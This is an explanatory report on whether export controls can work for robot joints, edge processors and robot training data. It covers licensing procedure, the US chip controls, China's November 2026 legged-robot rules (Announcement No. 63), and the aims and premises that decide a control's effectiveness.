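# Export controls beyond advanced chips: can actuators, edge-vision processors and training datasets be controlled effectively?

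## How export controls work, and the three kinds of goods at issue

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how go to certain countries, users or uses. Governments apply these rules mainly to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as a machine tool that can cut car parts or missile parts, or a thermal camera that can find lost hikers or enemy soldiers. The aim is to keep a foreign military from buying what it cannot easily make. A government can approve exports under a licence requirement, but refusing every application has the same effect as a ban.

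For decades these rules dealt mostly with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and conventional arms. Since October 2022 the United States has also used them to restrict advanced computer chips and hold back China's AI industry. Governments are now turning to the parts that let machines move and see. On 30 November 2026 China announced licence requirements for some legged robots, the powerful joints inside them and a wide range of robot software (Stan, 2026, *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*). Three kinds of goods are at issue: the actuators that move a robot, the cameras and small processors that let a machine see and react, and the data that trains the AI models steering it.

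### One camera, from factory to foreign buyer

A thermal camera forms its picture from heat instead of visible light. The American company FLIR, now Teledyne FLIR, makes many of them, some small enough for a drone. A Department of Energy guide gives a price of $6,000 for one, the Tau 2, which has a resolution of 640 by 512 pixels and captures 30 frames a second. Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants to buy it.

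The exporter first has to classify the camera. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that runs dual-use controls, publishes a control list, the official list of items that need a licence, usually defined by technical parameters. Each entry has a code based on the type of product and its measured characteristics. The Tau 2 falls under 6A003.b.4.b. Many manufacturers also sell a "slow video" version of the same model, which falls under 6A993. The *Export Control* page of GroupGets, a reseller, classes uncooled cameras as "fast" above 10 frames a second. That frame rate is a performance threshold, the measured value at which an item becomes controlled or moves to a stricter entry. A product that matches no entry is labelled EAR99 and, according to BIS's *What is an ECCN?*, needs no licence in most situations.

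Whether an exporter needs a licence also depends on the destination. BIS publishes a chart that sets countries against the reasons for controlling each item, and an X in the box means that a licence is required. GroupGets lists Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom as needing none for the fast camera, and 33 other countries as needing none unless the camera goes into certain military equipment. When BIS charged FLIR with causing export violations, it noted that cameras under 6A003 needed a licence for China and Hong Kong, for reasons of national security and regional stability. A product on the control list can still go to most of the world without a licence if the reason for controlling it applies to few countries. *Classification Details*, a repost of the US list, shows that robots able to adjust their own programs from sensor readings are controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons,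 which affect sales to a handful of countries.

The exporter must also screen the buyer against government lists of restricted parties, ask what the camera is for, and check whether a standing exception applies. If none does, the exporter applies for a licence. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each study the application alongside Commerce and recommend approval, refusal or return without action. Disagreements go up through a dispute process. GAO also found that BIS did not give the other departments ready access to all the relevant information, and had sometimes dropped licence conditions without consulting the departments that had agreed to them. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, the bureau processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025 and took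 62 days on average.

Officials can visit the buyer before deciding on a license, but they seldom do. Of the 1,840 end-use checks that BIS completed in fiscal 2025, 54 came before licensing and 1,786 after shipment. In a check after shipment, an export control officer visits the buyer's premises to see whether the goods are there and being used as stated. A "favorable" rating closes the matter. An "unfavorable" rating points to misuse or diversion, which is the movement of a lawfully sold item to a prohibited user, often through resellers or third countries. If the officer cannot get in or cannot find the buyer, the result is "unverified".

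These visits are rare in China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 of them against 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, or about one in ten thousand. That total includes goods that need no licence, so the rate for controlled goods is presumably higher. The audit also found that 99 of the 642 checks BIS had selected over five years were still open, including 23 that nobody had made. In 13 cases, staff added a buyer with an unsatisfactory result to the bureau's watch list only after the auditors pointed out the omission.

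Customs officers see goods only briefly and rely mostly on paperwork. Under China's new robot rules, exporters must mark controlled shipments as dual-use in the customs declaration. For robots that fall just short of the control thresholds, they must state that the robots are uncontrolled and list their specifications. This second requirement is sensible, since a dishonest exporter would describe a controlled robot as one of these. Customs can hold any shipment whose declaration it doubts.

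The licence requirement also covers re-exports, so a German distributor that buys the camera needs American permission to resell it to Hong Kong. Smugglers evade this requirement by reselling goods through intermediaries. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The charges are unproven, but their scale gives some idea of how much can move through intermediaries before anyone stops it.

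### Lists, uses, names and foreign-made goods

The camera needed a licence because its specifications matched an entry on a control list. List-based controls are clear, because an exporter can compare a product's data sheet with the list to see whether the product is covered. But a manufacturer can also read the list and design a product that falls just below a threshold.

A catch-all control covers unlisted items and depends on the intended use or user. An ordinary motor needs no licence until the exporter knows, or has been told, that the buyer will put it in a missile. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the usual international scope as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the systems that deliver them, plus military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. Some governments go further. China's 2020 Export Control Law allows a catch-all for any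 use that would endanger its "national security or national interests". Allen and Goldston (2025) point out in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* that the law leaves these terms largely undefined. A seller who asks no questions may learn nothing that triggers a catch-all control, so regulators publish warning signs that exporters must not ignore.

Governments also publish lists of named companies. The American version, the Entity List, requires a licence for sales to firms that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy, and BIS added 142 entries in 2025. Companies can reorganise faster than officials can list them. In November 2020 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, already on the list, sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, which then resumed partnerships with American suppliers, according to the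 Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending its lists to affiliates that listed companies own by half or more. It suspended that rule two months later, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027. China has its own list, and both governments evidently use such lists as bargaining chips. China barred dual-use exports to 16 American entities in April 2025 but has matched the American suspension with its own, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports a further two-month suspension from 10 November.

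Export controls would matter little if buyers could get the same items from factories abroad, so US law also covers some goods that never enter the United States. A foreign-made product falls under American controls if it contains more than a minimal share of US content. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can also fall under them if its maker used American technology, software or equipment. Few other governments have similar rules, and the lack of them weakened the controls Japan introduced in 2019, which required individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, Allen and Goldston note, which was legal and defeated much of the purpose.

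Controls also apply to intangible transfers, which are exports of software, data or know-how by electronic or personal communication, such as an upload or a video call. US rules can require a licence even for passing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States.

An import ban restricts what enters a country rather than what leaves it. In January 2025 BIS prohibited the import and sale of internet-connected vehicles containing certain Chinese or Russian hardware or software, because such cars could collect sensitive information or be open to sabotage. That rule does not limit what the Chinese army can buy, and neither would an American ban on importing Chinese robots. Import bans are also easier to enforce, because the government can watch its own border and its own buyers, whereas an export control depends on what happens abroad after the goods have left. News coverage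 often conflates the two, partly because BIS administers both.

### Who writes the rules

China's Ministry of Commerce is the counterpart of BIS in the United States, and it issued the November robot rules jointly with the customs administration. According to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), the ministry justified the rules by citing the machines' use in reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and promised to approve applications that meet the requirements. China has built up its powers quickly, with at least five laws since 2020 by Allen and Goldston's count. They find that it can now control exports by country, by company and beyond its own borders, which America's allies mostly cannot do.

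The European Union has a common control list, but its member states decide on licences and investigate and prosecute breaches. A government must require a licence for a listed item, but it may grant every application. Member states can also control additional items on grounds of public security or human rights, as the Netherlands did for chipmaking machines in 2023. The EU has no equivalent of the Entity List, so it has to use sanctions to target a particular company, and these need the unanimous agreement of member states. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issues export licences under a 1949 foreign trade law. It can add items to its control list without waiting for other countries, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. It also keeps a list of foreign companies, but only those of concern for weapons of mass destruction and certain military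 uses.

Much of what is on these national lists comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees on common lists of arms and dual-use items. The arrangement has no inspectors and cannot issue licences or impose penalties. Each member writes the agreed entries into its own law and applies them as it sees fit. New entries need the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years even when things go well. The founding document also rules out aiming the arrangement at any particular state, and China is not a member. Wassenaar is therefore of little use as a starting point for controlling a technology that changes every few months or for directing a control at one country, so governments have increasingly acted alone or in small groups.

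### The parts of a robot and a drone

A four-legged robot weighing 80 kilograms with its battery is of the heavy kind that China now controls. Such a robot typically has three joints in each leg, each containing an actuator that moves it. An actuator usually consists of a motor, a gear or screw, a position sensor and drive electronics. The motor spins fast but with little force. The gear trades that speed for torque, or turning force, so that the leg can push the body off the ground. The sensor measures the joint's angle, and the electronics correct the motor's current many times a second. If the gear has too much play or the sensor is too coarse, the robot stumbles.

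Cameras on the robot's body capture images of the stairs in front of it and send them to an edge processor, a small, low-power computer that runs AI models inside the device instead of in a data centre. The robot needs this processor on board because a radio link is too slow for keeping balance and may drop out. The processor runs an embodied model, an AI model that controls a physical machine. The model takes in images and joint angles and sends commands to the actuators.

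The model learned to do this from training data. For a robot, this data can come from recordings of people steering it by remote control, with camera images, joint angles and motor commands stored together, or from many hours of practice in simulation. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until its outputs fit the examples. SIPRI explains that developers usually have to structure, label and trim raw data before training, which builds the model's intended purpose into the data set. China's rules cover systems that collect data and train AI models for legged robots, including the two-legged robots that its hardware rules mostly leave out.

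A small drone with four propellers that can follow a vehicle at night has much less need of precision actuators. Its motors usually drive the propellers without gears, and its most precise mechanical part is the small motorised mount that keeps the camera steady. The thermal camera and edge processor matter more. The camera picks out the warm engine, and the processor runs a model that finds the vehicle in each frame and tracks it as it turns, so the drone can stay on its target even if jamming cuts the operator's radio link. The training data is a large set of thermal images in which people have marked the vehicles, ideally at many distances and in many kinds of weather.

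A single catalogue can supply much of this. SecurityInfoWatch's *Teledyne FLIR releases Boson+ and Hadron 640R+ radiometric thermal camera modules* describes small cameras that work with Teledyne FLIR's own models for detecting, tracking and classifying objects, and with processors from Nvidia, Qualcomm and others. The cameras carry a control code in the same family as the Tau 2's. The processor and the model need separate classification under different parts of the list. The data used to train the model may never pass through customs.

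### The chip controls as a model

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making advanced chips, to anyone in China. It also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. The chip designer Nvidia responded with versions for China that fell under the threshold because they exchanged data with one another at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. In October 2023 BIS changed the thresholds to cover those versions too. Rules in 2024 added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, and covered more foreign-made equipment. Policy has been less consistent since then. A worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, never came into real use. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's powerful H200 chip from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case review for China, while a separate proclamation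 put a 25 percent import tariff on such chips. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls the legality of this arrangement debatable. BIS tightened controls again on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule.

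These controls became a pattern for other technologies because they dealt with the difficulty of telling military buyers from civilian ones, which also arises with robots and drones. For years Washington had blocked chip sales to the Chinese military while the same chips went freely to Chinese civilian companies, some of them fronts for the military. Covering the whole country made the distinction unnecessary. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how the United States also moved up the supply chain, restricting first the chips, then the tools for making them, then the components of those tools. A robot's supply chain has the same general shape, from finished machine to joint to gear, so the method has an obvious appeal for someone who wants to slow a rival's robots. How far the chip controls slowed China is disputed, and they have also spurred its drive for self-reliance. But they started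 with an unusual advantage, because the most advanced chips require a type of lithography machine that only one company in the world, ASML of the Netherlands, can supply. That stage of production is a chokepoint, meaning one held by so few suppliers that withholding it leaves buyers without a near-term alternative, and a decision by the Dutch government was enough to close it.

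## What an effective control would achieve, and the argument for widening controls

Governments restrict exports for at least five reasons, and a control that serves one can be useless for another. Whether governments can control robot joints or datasets effectively therefore depends on what the controls are for.

### Five aims

Denial, the most ambitious aim, succeeds only if the target never gets the item or anything as good. China describes its controls on Japan in roughly these terms. In February 2026 it put 20 Japanese organisations, including Mitsubishi Shipbuilding, on a list of restricted buyers and another 20, including Subaru, on a watch list. The goal, according to a ministry statement translated in Sinocism (2026), was to halt Japan's "re-militarization" and its attempts to acquire nuclear weapons. Few controls on dual-use goods can achieve denial, because another country usually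 makes a similar product or can learn to.

Delay is a more realistic aim, meaning that the target still gets the capability, but later than it would have without the control. Allen and Goldston quote Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, who said in December 2023 that America was a couple of years ahead of China and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." A delay preserves a lead only if the leading country keeps advancing in the meantime.

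A control can also raise the target's costs, even if every part eventually arrives. Smugglers charge for their risk, substitutes may perform worse, and engineers have to redesign products around the parts they can get. The added cost presumably matters more for cheap drones, which armies buy in huge numbers, than for a handful of expensive machines.

A fourth aim is to keep a country's own products out of foreign weapons. Success depends on where those products end up, regardless of what else the foreign army buys.

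The last aim is bargaining power, which requires a control that hurts its target and is easy to lift. China has been open about this aim. On 5 August 2026 it tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a briefing from a Japanese trade-control body, lists that step among five declared countermeasures to American import bans and blacklistings. Sometimes one measure has two official purposes. In June the commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2026), explained new restrictions on 10 American organisations both as fulfilling non-proliferation duties and as a response to Washington's list of "Chinese military companies".

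A control can meet one of these standards and fail another, as happened with the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recounts how US export controls stopped Intel from supplying its Xeon processors for the machine. China used locally designed processors instead. Within about eighteen months the machine was the fastest in the world, and it remained so for two years. The control met the fourth standard because it kept American chips out of the machine, but it failed to slow Chinese supercomputing. It may have been worse than doing nothing, since Flynn estimates that it brought Chinese chip designers hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel would otherwise have earned.

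China's new robot controls could turn out the same way. A foreign army that cannot get a heavy robot dog from China may be able to buy one elsewhere. Boston Dynamics, an American maker of walking robots, already supplies military agencies that use its machines against improvised bombs. The existence of other suppliers is a serious weakness if Beijing wants to deny armies such robots, but it hardly matters if Beijing only wants to keep Chinese ones off foreign battlefields.

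### Six premises

The argument for extending controls from advanced chips to robot parts, small processors and training data needs six things to be true.

1. The item matters to the capability. Withholding it has to make the robot or weapon noticeably worse, or prevent it altogether. Training data may well qualify. Fenkell (2026), head of policy at the data company Scale AI, told a US House subcommittee that AI systems for physical machines need thousands of hours of real-world recordings before anyone can start labelling them. A finished humanoid robot looks like a weaker candidate. Associated Press' *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026) puts China's broad exemption for them down to their limited military potential.

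2. Officials can define the sensitive version. An exporter has to be able to tell it from the harmless one by measuring it or reading its data sheet. This is easy if armies need much better performance than civilian buyers do, and very hard if both want the same part.

3. The controlling states hold the supply. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official who testified alongside Fenkell, said that China makes the "limbs" of robots with key inputs from Japan, and can increasingly make actuators, gears and ball screws itself. An American control on those parts would withhold little from China. A Chinese control could withhold a good deal from America.

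4. Officials can detect transfers. Flynn noted that a single company made only a few dozen lithography machines a year, at $116 million each. It is hard to lose track of one. A robot joint fits in a suitcase, and a dataset can cross a border without any luggage at all.

5. The target cannot substitute quickly. It might make the part at home, buy from a country without controls, or redesign its product to use a worse part. Only the first of these takes much time in every case.

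6. The gains exceed the costs. The costs include lost sales, paperwork and retaliation, and also the money that the target now spends on building up the exporter's future competitors.

Official tests include many of the same criteria. According to the encyclopedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement*, members deciding whether to list an item must consider, among other criteria, its foreign availability, their ability to control its export, and whether it can be specified clearly and objectively. US officials identifying new technologies for control must consider foreign development of the technology, the effect of controls on American development, and how well controls would limit its spread, according to a footnote in CSET's summary of Flynn's paper.

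Each premise may look plausible alone, but a lasting delay depends on all six. Someone who is 80 percent confident of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 26 percent confident that they all hold. Goods that are easy to define are often easy to track, so the premises are not independent. The true figure would therefore probably be higher, though it would still be well below 80 percent.

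Other aims are easier to achieve. A government that only wants to keep its own products out of weapons needs a workable definition of the controlled items and decent enforcement, and can ignore what rival suppliers do. A control meant to raise costs can work despite a lot of smuggling. A government that wants bargaining power must control supply, but only until the negotiation ends.

### An invented example

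How long a control delays its target depends on smuggling and substitution. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the two combine.

Suppose a target country needs 100,000 actuators a year and has been importing nearly all of them. The supplier then stops granting licences. Diversion still brings in 40,000 a year. Home production is 10,000 in the first year, 40,000 in the second and 70,000 in the third.

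| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home production | 10,000 | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Diversion | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Total supply | 50,000 | 80,000 | 110,000 |
| Shortfall against 100,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | none |

The shortfall in any year is demand minus diversion minus home production, or zero if that is negative. The shortfalls add up to 70,000 actuators, which is a little over eight months of demand (0.7 of a year).

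If better enforcement cuts diversion from 40,000 to 20,000 a year and nothing else changes, the shortfalls become 70,000, 40,000 and 10,000, a total of more than fourteen months of demand. If smugglers instead bring in 60,000 a year, the only shortfall is 30,000 in the first year, or less than four months of demand. The same rule, with the same thresholds and penalties, could therefore cause a shortfall of about four months of demand or fourteen, depending on how well officials police resellers. Estimates of diversion are usually poor, so any forecast of a control's effect should have wide error bars.

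A shortfall equal to eight months of demand may not delay the army at all. Suppose the army needs 30,000 of the 100,000 actuators and the government supplies it first. Even in the worst year the country has 50,000, so the army gets all it needs and civilian factories bear the whole shortfall. That result might suit a supplier trying to slow the target's industry, but the army would at most pay a higher price for its actuators.

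Stockpiling could shrink the effect further. If the target had 70,000 actuators in stock before the control began, it would have no shortfall. Allen and Goldston cite reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a leading model of May 2024 on Nvidia chips that it had stockpiled before the controls of October 2022. China's robot rules take effect on 29 December, which gives foreign buyers about a month from the announcement to place orders. At the invented rate of demand, an ordinary month's purchases would be about 8,300 actuators, but worried customers might order more.

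These numbers lead to different conclusions under the other standards. Denial fails by the third year. The control also does a poor job of keeping the supplier's goods out of the target's machines, because 120,000 smuggled actuators get through in three years. Its bargaining value is greatest at the start and falls as the new factories open, so a supplier who wants concessions should ask for them early.

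### Who wants wider controls

The most direct American request for controls on robot processors came at the hearing on 17 March 2026 where Fenkell and Doshi testified. The hearing concerned Chinese AI and robotics companies, in particular DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree. The Star's *US sounds alarm over China’s humanoid robots amid security concerns* (2026), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, says the witnesses collectively, including executives from Scale AI and Boston Dynamics, called for export controls on AI inference chips, which run models that developers have already trained. In the written statements, however, only Doshi makes this request, asking the committee to support stronger controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to "consider expanding these controls to AI inference chips used in advanced robotics".

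Doshi argues that computing power is America's main remaining advantage, because China leads in energy, talent and manufacturing and can already use rare earths and magnets as leverage. Since robots increasingly rely on processors built into the machine itself, Doshi wants America to withhold those processors while China makes the limbs. Doshi cites estimates that the best American-designed AI chips are four to five times as capable as China's best, and that Huawei will produce at most 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

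Those numbers mostly describe chips for data centres. A robot uses a smaller, cheaper processor, and a lead in data-centre chips does not guarantee a lead in that kind. The comparison supports the premise about supply for the chips that America already controls, but edge processors would need separate evidence.

The executives asked for other measures. Fenkell asked Congress to have security agencies study America's reliance on Chinese robot data, and to make federal data usable for AI. Matthew Malchano of Boston Dynamics asked for a security review of foreign robots and a national robotics commission. Michael Robbins, who heads AUVSI, the trade association for makers of drones and other uncrewed vehicles, asked for limits on federal purchases of Chinese ground robots, restrictions on Chinese laser sensors in infrastructure, and support for American manufacturers. Most of these measures would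 protect the home market or strengthen domestic suppliers, where these companies have the most to gain. Malchano said that Boston Dynamics led the university research market from 2020 to 2022, but that cheaper Chinese robots, especially Unitree's, came to dominate it within 12 to 18 months. An import restriction would help with that directly, while a chip control would help only if it made Unitree's robots worse or more expensive.

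The closest thing to a proposed control on datasets again came from Doshi, who wanted the government committee that screens foreign investments to treat sensitive training datasets as critical technology. That might stop a Chinese investor from buying into a company that owns such data, but it would not stop the company from selling a copy.

In The Star's article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said he expected no major policy changes in the near term. He seems to have been right so far about export controls for robot chips, but the administration moved faster than he expected on imports. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 30)* (2026) reports that in late July the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made advanced robots, including humanoids and a broad range of networked mobile robots that weigh more than two kilograms and use AI to navigate.

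China's case for wider controls rests on military use, and Xinhua reports that the commerce ministry also presents the robot rules as a non-proliferation duty. The ministry's examples, reconnaissance and bomb disposal, if anything understate the military uses. Robbins described Chinese army footage of a Unitree robot dog firing an automatic rifle at targets, as well as exercises with robot dogs that could launch rockets.

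The evidence so far fits a security motive better than a search for bargaining power. Rui Ma, a China technology analyst quoted by the Associated Press, thinks China aims to limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign militaries. The ministry did not present the robot rules as a countermeasure, and said it had given advance notice to governments with which it holds export control talks. A licence requirement on finished robots would also put little pressure on the United States, which has just banned new ones, so any leverage would have to come mainly from the joints and software. China may still want bargaining power, since the rules came four months after the American import ban and it had openly used drone controls as retaliation in August. Licensing decisions over the next year should make the motive clearer. If China refuses mainly military buyers, the stated reason is probably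 the real one, but refusals that follow the state of trade talks would suggest it wants leverage.

### CSET's case against wide controls

In 2020, before the modern chip controls, Flynn argued that most inputs to AI were bad targets for export control, except for chipmaking equipment. American, Japanese and Dutch firms had 47, 30 and 17 percent of that market, and the machines took decades of experience to copy. Flynn opposed broad controls on AI chips unless controls on the equipment came first, because otherwise China would respond by building its own chip industry. Flynn also opposed new controls on general AI software, untrained algorithms and datasets without military use. Flynn considered specialised software and militarily sensitive data reasonable targets, but existing rules already covered them, for instance through controls on software "specially designed" for a controlled item.

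The argument about equipment has held up well. The US government largely adopted it in October 2022, although it restricted chips and equipment together. The argument also applies to robotics, where controlling joints but not the machines that cut their gears would give the target both a reason to make its own joints and the means to do so.

Flynn objected to controlling general software because companies give it away on purpose. The paper compares such software to a machine shop where users build their own specialised tools. Firms want as many people as possible to use it, so nobody has an incentive to police copying. This objection still applies to anything already public. China's new rules cover robot operating systems and simulation tools, which are close to the general software Flynn described. The rules can restrict what Chinese companies have kept private, but they cannot recall code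 that foreigners have already downloaded.

One model can now do many jobs. Malchano's testimony, for example, describes large models that help robots learn a wide range of useful tasks. Flynn assumed that each trained system could serve only "a single, narrow purpose", which made it fairly easy to separate military systems from the rest. If the same model can guide a warehouse robot and a military one, a rule about software made for weapons may not cover it. The US government tried a broader approach in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which created the first American control on model weights.

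The objection to controlling datasets needs more revision. Flynn offered little argument specific to data, and mostly grouped it with software and algorithms, saying that restricting them would hurt American companies and research. Robot data doesn't fit well in that group because it is expensive to collect and the companies that collect it often sell it. Fenkell described Chinese warehouses where robots work up to 17 hours a day only to generate it. If the owners of such data were never going to share it openly, the benefits of open sharing are a weak reason not to control it.

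But an American control would face a different problem, because most of the supply seems to be in China. By Scale's internal estimates, China has roughly 90 percent of the commercially available robot data industry and produces the data at a cost 60 percent below what American companies can match. Scale sells competing data and was asking for government help, so its estimate may be high. Even at half that share, China would have plenty of its own data and more to withhold than the United States.

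Flynn also worried that controls would drive away foreign researchers and damage the government's strained relations with AI companies. The second worry has probably faded. Flynn was writing after Google pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, whereas in 2026 Fenkell boasted to Congress about Scale's government work. Controls would still burden research and small companies, and nobody at the March hearing tried to estimate that burden for controls on robot chips.

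Import substitution is the part of Flynn's argument that matters most for the newer controls. China took less than a year and a half to replace a high-end Intel processor in a supercomputer, and the replacement was complex to engineer. Many motors, cameras and small processors are simpler and have more makers, so a target should often be able to replace them faster. Anyone who wants to control one of them needs to identify the production step that a rival would struggle to copy.

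## Robot joints: defining a controlled part by its performance

A government that wants to control exports of robot joints has to distinguish those fit for heavy military robots from the far larger number used in factory arms and toys. China's new rules do this mainly by a joint's maximum torque and its torque per kilogram.

### How a joint turns speed into torque

Mechanical power is torque times rotation speed, so a gear that cuts a motor's speed to a hundredth raises its torque a hundredfold, minus losses to friction. Suppose a motor delivers 2 newton-metres (N·m) at 3,000 revolutions a minute. With a 100-to-1 gear that loses a quarter of the power, the joint delivers 150 N·m at 30 revolutions a minute, which is more than the 98 N·m or so needed to hold a 20-kilogram weight at the end of a horizontal half-metre leg.

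Strain wave gears, which are common in robot arms, reach such ratios in one compact stage. The motor turns an oval plug inside the flexspline, a thin steel cup with teeth on its outside. The plug bends the cup into an oval, so that its teeth mesh at two opposite points with a rigid outer ring that has slightly more teeth. Each full turn of the plug moves the cup backwards by the difference in teeth:

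gear ratio = flexspline teeth ÷ (ring teeth − flexspline teeth)

If the flexspline has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, the flexspline moves back two teeth with each turn of the motor. The motor therefore turns 100 times for each turn of the flexspline. Many teeth mesh at the same time, so the gear has almost no play.

Many four-legged robots use planetary gears with ratios nearer 10 to 1, because their legs hit the ground hard. The motor's effective inertia at the joint grows with the square of the gear ratio, so a 10 to 1 gear multiplies it by 100 and a 100 to 1 gear by 10,000. A low ratio lets the leg give a little on impact, and designers recover the lost torque with a wider motor. China's rules are based only on the joint's output, so they treat both designs alike.

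Torque density is a joint's maximum torque divided by its mass. It matters because a walking robot has to carry its own joints. If a robot dog has twelve joints that weigh 2 kilograms each, they weigh 24 kilograms in total. Joints with the same torque but half the torque density would weigh 48 kilograms.

Torque and torque density don't measure speed, so two joints could match on both and still perform very differently. A joint that produces 220 N·m at 5 revolutions a minute delivers about 115 watts, while one that produces the same torque at 150 revolutions a minute delivers nearly 3,500. The slower joint might suit a crane and the faster one a running robot.

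### The four entries in Announcement No. 63

China's commerce ministry and customs administration set out the full rules in *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026), better known as Announcement No. 63. The announcement adds four entries to China's control list: 2B905.a for finished robots, 2B905.b for joints, 2D905 for software and 2E905 for technology (know-how).

A robot that walks on feet, or one with wheels on its legs, needs a licence if it meets any one of seven conditions.

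| Condition | Legged robot | Wheel-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | at least 80 kg with battery, under rated load, or 65 kg without battery | same |
| Temperature | works stably at 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below | same |
| Communications | radio set or satellite link | same |
| Top speed | at least 20 km/h | at least 25 km/h |
| Maximum range | at least 15 km | at least 25 km |
| Longest jump | at least 60 cm | at least 100 cm |
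| Highest climb | at least 30 cm | at least 80 cm |

The weight condition is ambiguous because it includes the words "under rated load", which Associated Press and Stan both leave out. If the total includes the payload, a 60-kilogram robot built to carry 40 kilograms counts as 100 kilograms and needs a licence. If the words only describe the test conditions, the same robot is 20 kilograms below the threshold. Unitree's B2, an industrial robot dog, is a likely test case. 吕 (2026), in *机器人出口管制将实施，宇树等相关概念股走弱*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that its status will depend on its configuration, its rated load and the authorities' ruling.

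The communications condition also needs interpretation. It uses the Chinese word *diantai*, which normally means a radio set. If the word also covered Wi-Fi, nearly every robot dog on the market would need a licence and the other six conditions would be pointless, so the ministry presumably means something narrower.

The joint entry applies to "integrated joints", which are complete actuators with built-in drive electronics. A joint is covered only if its maximum torque is above 200 N·m, its torque density is above 100 N·m/kg, and its maker specially designed it for a robot covered by 2B905.a. "Specially designed" is a legal test that limits a control to parts or software made for a controlled item.

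The software entry covers four kinds of product made for legged robots: operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots with cloud and edge computers, and systems for collecting data and training models. It lists the data-collection systems but not the recordings they produce. The technology entry has ten items, including dexterous hands, compliant joints, navigation, decision-making and the coordination of robot groups. Its only exemption is for motion and task control used in basic research.

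These two entries contain no performance thresholds, so as written, a crude simulator for legged robots needs a licence just as the best one does. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that Gao Junyao, a robotics researcher at the Beijing Institute of Technology, gave China National Radio in *部分腿式机器人为何启动出口管制？* (万, 2026). Gao said the rules include key software and technology because, beyond a certain level of capability, they could help turn a product into a military one.

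### Humanoids and the press

The four entries treat two-legged robots differently. A technical note defines a legged robot as one that moves on one or more legs, which includes humanoids. A separate note exempts one- and two-legged robots from 2B905.a, unless they can join together into a controlled machine, as two bipeds might lock into a four-legged one. Since the joint entry depends on 2B905.a, a joint made only for an exempt humanoid needs no licence under the joint entry, however strong it is. The software and technology entries, however, apply to all types of legged robot. A Chinese company may therefore be able to export a humanoid without a licence but need one to send a foreign partner the software that makes it walk.

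Several press accounts describe the controls inaccurately. The headline of a Swedish report, *Kina stoppar export av stora humanoida robotar* (Stenlund, 2026), announces a halt to exports of large humanoid robots, which is wrong about both the halt and the humanoids. Slashdot's *China Curbs Some Humanoid Robot Exports Over Security Concerns* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that the controls can "potentially cover" humanoids because the rules focus on robots with one or more legs. That reading follows from the definition but omits the exemption for most finished machines.

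*机器人出口新规发布* (2026), which 东方财富网 reprinted from the Chinese financial paper STAR Market Daily, makes the opposite mistake by putting one- and two-legged robots outside the whole announcement. It also says joints are controlled if they exceed either the torque or the density threshold, when they must exceed both. Associated Press describes the exemption correctly but writes "wheeled robots" where the Chinese text says wheel-legged robots. The announcement does not cover a delivery robot that only rolls.

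Two short news reports describe the exemption's scope correctly. TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) says the exemption applies only to the hardware category, and *中国将部分“腿式”机器人、技术和关节纳入出口管制* (2026), from the business outlet Caixin (财新网), says the rules include technology and software for all kinds of humanoids.

The difference matters to companies such as UBTech, a Chinese humanoid maker. UBTech said it expected no direct effect on its business or products, according to *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？* (易, 2026), an article for the business site Huxiu. That seems right for its finished robots. But 易 adds that companies must check software and technology separately, and that several Chinese robot makers now expand abroad through open developer platforms, software licences and joint research. Humanoids also leave the factory with an operating system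 installed, and the announcement has no provision on whether selling the robot counts as exporting the software.

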